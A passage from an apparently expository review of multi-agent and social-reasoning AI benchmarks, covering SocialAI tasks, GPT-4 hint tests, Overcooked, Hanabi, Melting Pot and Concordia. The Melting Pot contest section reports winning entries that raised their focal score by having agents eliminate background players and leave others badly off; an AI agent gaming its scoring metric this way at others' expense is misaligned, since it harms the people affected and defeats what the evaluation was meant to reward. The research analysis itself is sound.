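One version of CoinThief marked the coins that the thief could see with a different code in the agent's input. The agent still had to count and give the answer, but no longer had to work out the thief's view. PPO rose from 45% to 81%, and PPO with the bonus from 47% to 75%. So the agents could do most of the remaining work, and their main difficulty was working out what the thief saw. Comparing these results with the Unsocial score of 38% gives a rough measure of how much PPO had learned about the thief's view. PPO scored 43 points above the Unsocial score when it was shown exactly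 what the thief saw, and 7 points above it when it was not.

It is less clear that the missing ability was social. To work out what the thief sees, the agent has to place a five-by-five square over the room twice, each time from a position and direction other than its own, without double-counting any coins. An agent might also fail if the thief were replaced with a lamp and the question were how many coins it lights up. Testing this would show how much of the difficulty is geometry.

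The other simplification removed the liar from TalkItOut, so asking the remaining guide is enough. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) had already tried this in *SocialAI 0.1*, using a preliminary version of the benchmark that contained only TalkItOut, with a limit of 40 steps and no greetings. A plain PPO agent still ignored everyone and succeeded in 25% of episodes, the same as an agent that could not receive speech. Adding an exploration bonus raised the PPO agent's success rate to 99.6%.

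The bonus gave the agent a small reward for each new sentence it heard. Since the characters speak only when spoken to, this in effect rewarded the agent for getting answers. Once the agent was asking questions, the ordinary reward was enough for it to learn what to do with the replies. This is the clearest success in the early SocialAI work. The agent found the right door almost every time, and since the guide was the only source of information about that door, the agent must have been using what the guide said.

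With the liar back in the room, the score of the agent with the bonus fell to 24%. The corresponding score in version 1.0 was 12%, well below guessing. Kovač and colleagues suggest that such agents lack the built-in biases needed to infer that different characters have different intentions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents scored below 50%. An agent that suspected no one and trusted whichever guide it asked first would leave by the right door in 50% of episodes, since it would ask the honest guide first half the time.

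One possible reason is that the bonus led the agent to question everybody. Its history then contained two conflicting colours, and neither predicted the reward well enough for the agent to start learning from it. The agent also has to match the name in the wizard's answer with the name attached to one of two other messages. Three signs on a wall, one of which names the sign to believe, would pose the same puzzle without involving intentions, but neither version of the benchmark includes such a control. Kovač and colleagues tried several other network designs in version 0.1, including one that let the agent focus on particular parts of the dialogue, but none solved the full task.

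### Whether a script can stand in for a partner

Even an agent that solved all seven tasks would have dealt only with characters that follow fixed rules, which it can learn in the same way as it learns how a machine works. The greeting in TalkItOut has the same function as the coin in a ticket machine. If a programmer renamed the wizard "ticket machine" and left the numbers in the agent's input unchanged, PPO would learn the same behaviour.

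This objection is a problem for the claim that peers are not objects. In version 0.1, Kovač and colleagues made that claim about the scripted characters themselves, arguing that these can have complex and changing internal states. In version 1.0, they made it about social agents such as humans, and said that the scripted characters simulate such agents. The later wording is easier to defend, because the wizard's internal state records little more than whether the agent has greeted it.

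*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) discusses a related objection from Aru and colleagues that deep-learning systems may solve theory-of-mind tasks through shortcuts. For instance, an agent could learn which arrangements of coins tend to go with which answers without representing what the thief sees.

Kovač and colleagues have several reasons for using scripts anyway. Training many learning agents together is difficult, and researchers who do it usually have to make the language very simple, sometimes only a few bits. Scripts made the two simplified tasks possible and reduced the computation needed, although the final experiments still took about 5,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Children also enter a culture where others already follow the conventions, rather than negotiating them from scratch. In this respect a character with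 fixed habits is a fairly realistic partner, though a parent adapts to the child and the wizard does not. Kovač and colleagues name more adaptive characters as a possible improvement. Other researchers have used partners that are themselves trained, which creates different problems.

These are good reasons to start with scripts, but they do not answer the objection. An agent that fails with a partner simpler than any person very probably lacks the skill, if the simplified tasks rule out other causes, but one that succeeds may have the skill or may have learned the script. In the SocialAI school, Kovač and colleagues cite Aru and colleagues on this point, accept it, and say that tests of generalisation are crucial for telling the two apart. Their own agents did poorly on such tests. PPO failed when the character pointed to doors. In the room with the colour hint, GPT-4 fell from 75% to 55%,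 about what a coin toss would give, when all its worked examples with a character involved other objects, such as levers. But with 20 episodes per condition, the drop from 15 successes to 11 could easily be chance.

An agent that depends on its partner may still understand very little about it. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a scripted expert shows an agent the right order in which to visit a set of coloured spheres. The trained agent could not solve the task if the expert was absent from the start, so it would outperform a partner-blind copy. But when the expert started making mistakes halfway through an episode, the agent kept following it. The liar in TalkItOut tests for this weakness. An agent that simply does what it hears would fail half the time, so only a score well above 50% would show that it considers who is speaking.

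### Later agents

The scores in the table come from a single network design from 2021. No later results on these seven tasks seem to have been published, and Kovač and colleagues moved on to the SocialAI school, which they describe as a tool for building experiments rather than a benchmark. The closest recent work uses other tasks.

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts language agents in a game that resembles *Among Us* and is built on the same grid software. Five crew members have to complete tasks around the map while two impostors sabotage the work and eliminate them. From time to time everyone votes on whom to expel. The players cannot talk, so each has to judge the others by what it has seen them do.

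Shindo and colleagues faced the same problem as Kovač and colleagues, since an agent that navigates badly learns little about its companions. Whereas the coin labels removed only the social inference, Shindo and colleagues kept it and took over much of the navigation by suggesting the best next action. In games without impostors, these suggestions raised the strongest model they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, from completing half its tasks to completing all of them. Even with the suggestions, the agents were not good at finding impostors. On average, 29.9% of the crew's votes went to an impostor, compared with 33% for random votes, and larger models were not reliably better.

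These were open-weight models released by 2025, so the result does not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Shindo and colleagues report that the models relied on shallow cues and did not build up evidence over time, but the voting score alone does not show how much evidence there was. If the impostors did nothing suspicious within a crew member's view, nobody could have voted better than chance. TalkItOut avoids this weakness because its wizard is designed to always name the honest guide, so a perfect agent could always succeed.

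Results on a related skill are much better. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave models 600 tasks that required making another character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of them, more than the human participants did. An agent generally has to keep track of what the other character can see to do this, so a current language model would probably do far better than 45% on a text version of CoinThief.

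## Pointing, joint attention and swapped roles

In CoinThief, an agent had to work out what another character could see. Children soon use that ability to work out why somebody is pointing, attend to things together with an adult, and take over another person's part in a game. The SocialAI school tests such skills, which Kovač and colleagues took from the work of the developmental psychologists Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner.

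### What a child understands about pointing

Suppose two people are looking for a ball, and one points at a cupboard. The gesture only picks out the cupboard. To conclude that the ball may be inside, the other has to consider why anyone would draw attention to a cupboard just then. If the two were deciding which furniture to sell, the same gesture would mean something else. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, calls this inference recursive because it places one person's thoughts inside another's. The observer has to think something like "she intends me to know where the ball is".

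Infants can follow pointing and point for others at about a year old. In *Twelve-month-olds' comprehension and production of pointing*, Behne, Liszkowski and colleagues had an adult point to where a toy was hidden. The infants mostly found it, and many of them also swapped roles and pointed for the adult.

Great apes mostly fail a very similar test, in which a person points to whichever of two buckets contains food. According to Tomasello, apes sometimes follow the gesture and look at the right bucket but do not infer that the food is there. They do poorly when the finger is 20 cm or more from the bucket and better when it is within about 10 cm, perhaps because the gesture then looks like reaching.

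Tomasello's explanation is that human children acquire shared intentionality, the ability to form goals and direct attention jointly with others, in two steps. Joint intentionality appears at around nine months. A child who builds a tower with an adult can then understand that "we" are building it and that "you" and "I" have different jobs. Collective intentionality appears at around three years, when the "we" extends to a whole group. The child may then correct a playmate because "this is how we do it". In *Shared intentionality*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) argue that sharing transforms skills that also exist in an individual form, which they find most clearly in chimpanzees. Gaze following, for example, develops into joint attention.

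Kovač and colleagues concentrated on abilities that develop by about nine months of age, because they think researchers should tackle these before the more complex abilities of three-year-olds. They treat human abilities as a source of research goals, and do not claim that an artificial agent must acquire social skills the way a child does, or even that it needs recursive inference to do well at a game like Pictionary.

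### How one tree produces many tasks

To find out whether a skill carries over to new situations, an experimenter needs many tasks that differ in known ways. The SocialAI school generates these tasks from a parameter tree. At the start of each episode, a program moves down the tree and sets each parameter it reaches, either at random or according to a curriculum. The value it chooses determines which parameters it sets next.

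The parameter at the top is the type of environment. If the program picks "information seeking", the apple is out of reach until the agent uses the right object, and a character knows which object that is. The program then has to settle the following:

| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Objects | boxes, switches, levers, generators, doors, or a marble to push |
| What the agent must do to get help | nothing; make eye contact; say "Help, please"; do both at once |
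| Kind of help | give a hint; get the apple for the agent |
| Kind of hint | point; name a colour; say how close the agent is ("Cold" to "Hot"); demonstrate |
| Character | present, absent |
| Number of objects | one, two |

Choosing boxes, eye contact and a pointing hint produces the room with the two boxes. The options combine into more than a hundred tasks, and an experimenter can keep any branch of the tree out of training and use it as the test.

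The last two parameters produce the asocial version of a task, which contains a single object and nobody to ask, so an agent can learn how a door works without learning anything about partners. In collaboration tasks, a fence separates two participants with different jobs. For the asocial version of these tasks, the program removes the partner and starts the episode with the partner's job already done.

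### Pointing at doors

In the pointing experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained PPO agents with an exploration bonus on five problems in which a character pointed to one of two objects: boxes, switches, levers, generators, or generators that the agent had to push a marble onto. The agents also practised the asocial door task. In the test, they faced two doors, and a character pointed to one of them.

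Without the door practice, an agent might have failed the test simply because it had never opened a door. After the practice, the agents had used doors and pointing separately, so the test only required them to combine the two.

Averaged over eight training runs, the agents succeeded in 95.2% of episodes on the training problems and 45.2% of episodes with the doors. An agent that always opened a door at random would succeed in 50%. The agents must have opened a door in most episodes, because otherwise they would have had to choose much better than chance to reach 45.2%. They could evidently use doors, but the pointing did not help them choose.

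The agents therefore learned from the five training problems only what to do when a character points at a lever or a box, and not the general meaning of pointing. They succeeded with the boxes where apes mostly fail with the buckets, but this is no reason to think they understand intentions better than apes do, because they had practised that exact situation many times and been rewarded for getting it right.

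It is less clear why the skill failed to carry over. Kovač and colleagues suggest that the agents could not infer what the gesture meant in a new context. But the asocial practice may also have taught them to walk straight to a door, since that was the fastest way to an apple there. Doors were the only objects the agents had always met alone. An agent that walked straight to a door in the test would never make eye contact, so the character would never point. That would still be a social failure, since a competent agent facing two doors and a person would look to the person for help, but the agent would have failed to seek information rather than to interpret it. Counting how often the agents made eye contact could distinguish these explanations, which the success rate cannot do.

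The preprint's supplement describes two versions of the experiment that use words instead of pointing. When the character named a colour, the agents reached 95.9% in training. When it called out how close they were, they reached 71.4%, but only because two of the eight runs fell to zero, so the other six must have averaged about 95%. With doors, both kinds of agent failed again.

### Knowing that attention is shared

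For Tomasello, joint attention requires that two individuals look at the same thing and that both know they are doing so together. This shared knowledge is hard to test for. Researchers used to look for infants who glanced back and forth between a toy and an adult's face, but an infant might do that just to check that the adult is still there, or is not about to take the toy away.

Tomasello describes a cleverer experiment with Wolf. A child or an ape came into a room where a person was watching a video, and watched too. The person looked at the newcomer either just as the video came on or only after it was over. The newcomer watched the same video with the person in both conditions, but only the early look showed that the person knew they were watching it together. Children then chose to be closer to a person who had looked early, while for apes it made no difference. Yet in an earlier experiment,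 apes had stayed closer to a partner after watching the same video than after watching different ones. Watching together seems to affect apes, but there is no sign that it matters to them whether the partner knows they are doing so.

Kovač and colleagues tried to test agents for the same awareness. In their version, the character names the colour of the right object once the agent has made eye contact, as before. Until then, it names the colour of one of the two objects at random. The agent should ignore these stray words, because the character is not yet taking part in the exchange. Agents that did well without the stray words could not master the task when they were added.

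Kovač and colleagues think the stray words were too misleading because they named the right object half the time. An agent that followed them would get the apple often enough to keep following them. The exploration bonus may have made this worse, because agents could now collect it for hearing words without making eye contact.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent knew its attention was shared. An agent with a memory could follow the simple rule of acting on the last colour it heard after making eye contact. With enough training, PPO might find that rule without representing what the character knows. The video experiment is much less vulnerable to this problem because the children got no reward for responding to the early look, so they could not have learned such a rule during the test.

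### Taking over the partner's job

If an adult tickles a child's arm, the child may respond by tickling the adult's arm, which psychologists call role-reversal imitation. A child who merely copied the movement would tickle its own arm. Tomasello explains role reversal by joint intentionality, in which the child understands the game as one activity with two roles and can therefore learn about the other role while playing its own.

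Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, tested chimpanzees and children aged three and five on two tasks in which the partners had different jobs. Both species managed to work together. When participants later changed jobs, experience in the other role helped the children but not the chimpanzees. Fletcher and colleagues infer that children form a "birds-eye-view" of the whole activity.

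The evidence about chimpanzees is weaker than this suggests. Tomasello concedes that the task may have been too complex for them to pick up the other role by watching. In a simpler task, most chimpanzees that held two tools gave their partner the one it needed, so they knew something about the other job. Warren, McEwen and Call (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, also mention a joint task, apparently the same one, in which chimpanzees learned a role 50% faster if they had already played the other. That difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that there was no difference.

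Warren and colleagues then ran their own experiment with ten chimpanzees. A see-saw tipped a grape towards the chimpanzee, which pulled it in on a strip of paper. A person flipped the see-saw for half of the animals, and a falling lever flipped it for the rest, so the second group learned the same job without a partner. When the help stopped, the two groups did not differ in how well they managed the missing step. But the animals that had worked with a person copied the person's action, while the others found different methods. Warren and colleagues caution that few animals solved the problem, so the difference may just reflect individual habits.

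Kovač and colleagues adapted the experiment of Fletcher and colleagues to PPO agents, using a task called MarblePass. The passer pushes a marble to the right side of the room, and the finisher pushes it into a machine that produces an apple for each of them. Kovač and colleagues trained agents as finishers with a scripted passer, then switched them to being passers and measured how quickly they learned the new role.

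The control agents practised the asocial version, in which the marble is already on the right side and the agent pushes it into the machine alone. They learned the same things about marbles and machines as the finishers, but nothing about passing. Agents with no training would have been a misleading comparison, because a former finisher already knows how to walk, push a marble and eat an apple. It would probably learn to pass faster than a beginner even if it had never paid attention to its partner. If former finishers then learned to pass faster than the control agents, they must have picked up something from their partner.

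Over nine runs, the control agents learned to pass slightly faster than the agents that had practised finishing with a partner. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the finishers had learned to wait for the marble to arrive, whereas both the control task and the passer's job require an agent to start pushing straight away.

Perhaps the agents needed more experience of swapping. Kovač and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with agents that had also practised both roles in six other collaborative tasks, 13 environments in all. This time, former finishers and control agents did not differ significantly. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the broader training made agents less fixated on the finisher's habits, but taught them nothing useful about the passer. (A figure caption in the article has the agents showing role reversal, but this contradicts the text and the data and is probably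 a typing error.)

The result is not surprising, since PPO reinforces only the agent's own actions, and watching a partner push a marble does not directly make the agent more likely to push one. The finisher's input included the passer's position and latest action, but the finisher could earn its full reward by responding only to the marble's arrival. The experiment's control is therefore more valuable than its result about PPO, because comparing former finishers with untrained agents could easily have suggested a social skill that did not exist.

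A similar problem came up when Kovač and colleagues tested imitation. A character showed the agent how to use an object, ate the apple and put everything back. The agent then had to do the same, and a wrong move put the apple out of reach for the rest of the episode. Agents with a small exploration bonus solved the training problems perfectly, but they ignored the demonstrations and worked out over many episodes how each object behaved, so their training scores alone would have been very misleading. Agents with a large bonus kept making eye contact and neglected the task. None of the agents could use a demonstration to operate a door they had never seen, the only part of the experiment that required imitation.

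### Making a social routine easier to learn

Bruner called pragmatic frames "formats", and peek-a-boo is one example. Adults help children learn such routines through scaffolding, which means doing the parts of a task that are still too hard for the child and handing them over one by one. An adult helping a child build a pyramid of blocks might start by building in front of the child to get its attention. Later the adult passes the child blocks to connect, then only makes suggestions, then only confirms that a move was right, until the child can build the pyramid alone.

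Kovač and colleagues tried something similar with a routine that PPO had trouble learning. The agent has to say "Help, please" while making eye contact with the character, who then says at each step how close the agent is to the right object. An untrained agent rarely does this by chance, just as it rarely asks for directions by chance in TalkItOut.

Agents that trained only on the full routine did not learn it. Other agents first trained on a mixture of easier and harder versions. One group practised with all four ways of getting help in the table above, from doing nothing to combining speech with eye contact. Another group also had episodes in which the character got the apple and left it for the agent to eat. Once an agent reached a set success rate, it moved on to the full routine. Both groups learned it, and the group with the wider range of help learned it faster. (Kovač and colleagues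 count 18 training environments for one group and 36 for the other. Six kinds of object and four introductions would make 24, or 48 with two kinds of help, and they do not explain the difference.)

All these agents used PPO without an exploration bonus. In a separate experiment, an agent with a bonus learned the same routine without scaffolding and succeeded in 97.9% of episodes. Changing either the agent or its training tasks can therefore overcome this obstacle, so the earlier failures on complicated social routines do not show that PPO cannot learn them.

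This version of scaffolding is much cruder than Bruner's. An adult watches what a particular child can do and adjusts the help, whereas the program mixed all levels of difficulty and withdrew the help once. The final tasks were also part of the training, so the experiment measured whether agents could learn a routine, not whether they could use it in a new situation.

### GPT-4 and the coloured boxes

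Language models are trained on text that describes people giving hints, so they might do better than the pointing agents. Kovač and colleagues tested six language models, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4, on the text version of the room in which a character names the colour of the right box. They gave the models five solved episodes and then 15 steps to get the apple.

GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 rooms. How likely is that by guessing? If an agent always opens a box and picks it by coin toss, the probability of at least k successes in 20 rooms is

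$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}$$

If GPT-4 had guessed at random, the probability of 15 or more right answers out of 20 would be about 0.02 (21,700 of 1,048,576 equally likely sequences), so it probably used the hint.

In the second test, Kovač and colleagues gave GPT-4 worked examples with a hint only for problems with other objects, such as levers and switches. The worked examples of the box problem had no character in them. GPT-4 succeeded in 11 of 20 rooms. Random guessing would do at least that well about 41% of the time, so this result isn't evidence that GPT-4 used the hint.

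Kovač and colleagues go further and conclude that GPT-4 chose at random, but twenty rooms are too few to establish that. If GPT-4 had a 65% chance of success in each room of both tests, it would succeed in 15 or more rooms of the first test about one time in four, and in 11 or fewer rooms of the second about as often.

The comparison with guessing is also valid only if GPT-4 always reached a box in time. The weaker models all scored far below 50%, so they probably often failed to open any box. If GPT-4 sometimes ran out of steps too, it may have chosen boxes better than its 55% suggests.

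The test also gave the models very little room to reason in writing. GPT-4 could generate only three tokens at each step, enough for "move forward" but not for working out what the character meant. Kovač and colleagues presented the experiment as a demonstration of their software, and expected models that could reason in writing before acting to do better. Given how well GPT-5 did in the tasks of Slater and colleagues, a current model would very likely follow the colour word with any of these objects.

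However, a high score today would be harder to interpret. Kovač and colleagues have published their code, and their preprint includes the worked examples, so newer models may have been trained on both. A fresh test would need objects and hints that do not appear in either, and the parameter tree makes these fairly easy to add.

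## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

The tests with doors and boxes checked whether a skill carries over to new objects, while the character giving the hints stayed much the same. Researchers can also change the partner. A nurse who has worked with one surgeon for years may hand over the right clamp at a glance. Some of that is skill at working with people, and some is a code that only those two share. To find out how much is skill, one would have to pair the nurse with another surgeon.

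An agent can cooperate with unfamiliar partners if it does well with competent partners it has never trained with or made arrangements with. An agent with only a private code cannot do this, because the code is an arbitrary convention it settled on with its training partners.

### Four training runs in a corridor

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor, and each keeps either to its own left or to its own right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. A researcher trains a pair of agents from scratch four times, changing only the random seed. The pairs in runs A and B settle on left, and those in runs C and D on right. The researcher then pairs agents from every run with agents from every other:

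| | A (left) | B (left) | C (right) | D (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the diagonal, both agents come from the same run, and every run scores 1.0. The other 12 entries pair agents from different runs. Only four of them are 1, so their mean is 4/12, or 0.33. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages for S runs in this way. If $M_{ij}$ is the score of an agent from run i with a partner from run j, then

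$$\text{self-play}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}M_{ii},\qquad \text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}M_{ij}$$

Low scores in both self-play and cross-play mean that the agents cannot play the game. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score means that they can play it, but only with partners who share their conventions. Four runs are too few for a reliable estimate. If each run picks a side at random, all four will pick the same side one time in eight, and cross-play will be a perfect 1.0 even though the training method is no better.

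Training together can even favour a choice that fails with new partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so two strangers who each pick one of them at random earn 0.11 on average, whereas they would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth. Agents that trained together settled on one of the 1-point levers, got full marks with their training partner, and failed completely with agents from other runs.

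Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which relabels the game at random for each agent during training. One agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh, so "pull the third lever" no longer works as a code. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn from the set Φ of those that leave the game itself unchanged. Agents that trained this way chose the 0.9 lever, both with their own partners and with strangers.

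They did so without learning anything about the stranger. Hu and colleagues were studying zero-shot coordination, in which the designers agree on a training method in advance and the agents get no time to adapt to each other. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, a partner may have been built by any method, and the agent usually has to learn about that partner as they play.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

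Overcooked is a video game about a busy kitchen. In the simplified version that researchers use, two cooks put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), which makes the kitchens awkward to move around in.

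*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) introduced this version and compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained to work with a simple model of human play. The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but significantly worse than the other agents when paired with the human model. Games with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues thought the better agents gained by adapting to what the person was doing. However, a planning program showed the advantage only when it had the exact human model it was playing with, so an agent that knows one partner in advance can appear to be good at cooperating with partners in general.

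One response was to train agents with a wide range of partners. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents, including earlier, weaker versions of them. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes such an agent that kept adding onions when its human partner wanted to make tomato soup. The mixed soups were worth nothing. All the agent's training partners had tried to score as many points as possible, so it had never trained with one that simply preferred tomatoes.

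*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a better result. Four agents each cooked with people from a group of 25, and one agent, CoMeDi, beat the average of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner. The p-value was 0.045, which is rather weak evidence given that any of the four agents could have beaten that average.

Hanabi is a card game in which everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. The team has to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each hint about a colour or number uses one of a limited supply of tokens, and the third mistake ends the game. A good hint therefore has to convey more than its literal content, which encourages players to invent codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair for whom "blue" means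 "play your leftmost card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, describes a less arbitrary convention that a human newcomer might guess, used by an earlier agent that took any hinted card to be playable.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2019 an agent playing with copies of itself averaged 24.61 points. Even agents trained with other-play did worse with unfamiliar partners. In three-player games, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports, they scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 in teams from three separate training runs, and 12.18 in teams with bots that imitated people. Agents trained with off-belief learning had a much smaller gap between the first two scores and also scored higher with the bots.

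Researchers usually create "strangers" by changing only the random seed, although a real stranger would come from another laboratory with its own code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences in code matter. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in programming details, trained each with eight seeds on a cooperative game called Yokai, and discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. Partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions scored 4.85, so changing only the seed seems to be a reasonable shortcut, at least for this method in this game. It does not replace testing with partners that learned in a different way, given the drop from 17.36 to 12.18.

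### Melting Pot and mixed motives

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players share the same goal. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In one game, Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Somebody has to clean it, and whoever does picks fewer berries.

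Melting Pot calls the physical world of such a game a substrate. A researcher trains a focal population of agents on the substrate, then tests it in scenarios that add a background population the agents have never met. DeepMind built over 80 scenarios on 21 substrates. The background players are also trained agents, some directed by a small program, such as one that has the agent clean the river only while others are cleaning.

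In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with local habits. A third mode fills every position with copies of one agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves like that. The score is the average reward R of the focal agents alone:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_iR_i$$

Here N is the number of players, m is the number of focal agents, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background player. Leibo and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The best was often an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself.

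They found that training scores could be very misleading. Some agents, called prosocial, had trained with rewards shared across the group. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is risky unless others cooperate too, two kinds of prosocial agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but in the tests they scored close to random play. They had only met cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

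### How entrants won the Melting Pot contest

In 2023 a contest invited teams to submit focal populations for four of the substrates. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that more than 600 people took part. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline on 51 held-out scenarios. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training an agent. These included rules for telling focal agents from background players and for avoiding enemy fire.

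The formula explains why this worked. Suppose two focal agents and one background player divide a territory worth 3 points equally, so the focal score is 1. If the two focal agents eliminate the background player and split its share, the score rises to 1.5. A video from the contest shows almost exactly this: two focal agents kill the only background player and then share the territory peacefully. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal scores often left the background players badly off, and that hand-written policies were the worst in this respect. The teams were maximising the number that determined their rank, so it would be a little unfair to call this cheating, but the contest was supposed to reward agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit others.

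The held-out scenarios were also partly familiar to the teams. For ten days before the final, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and could adjust their entries. The organisers concluded that the final scenarios had resembled the public ones more than expected, and that ranking teams separately on each substrate would have prevented some from winning by doing well on only a few.

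In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results to see where the best entries had earned their points. Annotators had marked which social abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers used these annotations to estimate each entry's social abilities and its performance when a scenario required none of them. The high-ranking entries stood out for their estimated performance in scenarios that required no social abilities, while some lower-ranking entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following.

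The estimates are rough. Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the 16 marked abilities, dropping duplicates and those whose presence was not associated with lower scores, and the model's predictions were too poor to use for several entries. Still, the videos are consistent with their conclusion that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage where cooperation was unnecessary.

### Concordia

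The successor contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, used language agents. It ran on Concordia, software in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do in a simulated world. A game master decides what happens, tells each agent what it observes, and calculates the scores. In one scenario, friends who prefer different pubs want to spend the evening together, and a pub may close unexpectedly. In others, workers decide whether to strike, merchants haggle over fruit, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

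*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Every entry ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams supplied only the harness around it. This prevented rich teams from buying a better model and meant that differences between entries came from the harness. As in Melting Pot, the agents appeared as residents and as visitors in scenarios the teams had not seen.

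The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers had tagged each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with scores 10 to 20 percentage points lower. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

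The contest's design does not really support the conclusion that language agents are poor at persuasion. There were only 14 held-out scenarios, and those that require persuasion also differ from the rest in other ways. The model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and agents lost track of their goals, which would hurt them in a solitary task as well. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues accept that the gap may reflect overfitting rather than a limit on what language models can do. The contest therefore gives decent evidence that harnesses tuned on familiar situations carry over badly to new ones, but very little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

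### Language models at the Hanabi table

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five, playing ten games at each size. The players on each team were separate copies of the same model. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly scored above 13, and the others below 10. With the most helpful prompt, which listed what each card could still be, the best models averaged 15 to 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23.

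Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed two models. When the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn, teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. In contrast, a mixed team of reinforcement-learning agents may do far worse than a team of either kind alone.

This suggests that the two models had no incompatible conventions, which is unsurprising. "Self-play" here means only that the players are copies of the same model. The copies usually have not practised Hanabi together, so they have had no reason to develop a private convention. Both models were presumably trained on human advice about the game, and both received the same instructions. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pairing.

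Dizdarević and colleagues set a harder test, with partners that follow the conventions of an online community of Hanabi players. They first trained these partners to imitate more than 100,000 human games, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from human play. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, played 100 games in each condition:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
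|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Best trained agent | 21.04 | 14.03 |
| Human-like partners with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The best two-player agent was trained with off-belief learning, without any human games. Dizdarević and colleagues did not have a three-player version of it, which is partly why DeepSeek-R1 leads in the three-player games. In the two-player games, a description of the conventions nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's score, so its low score without the description was partly due to unfamiliar conventions. Even with the description, it scored less than half as much as the best agent.

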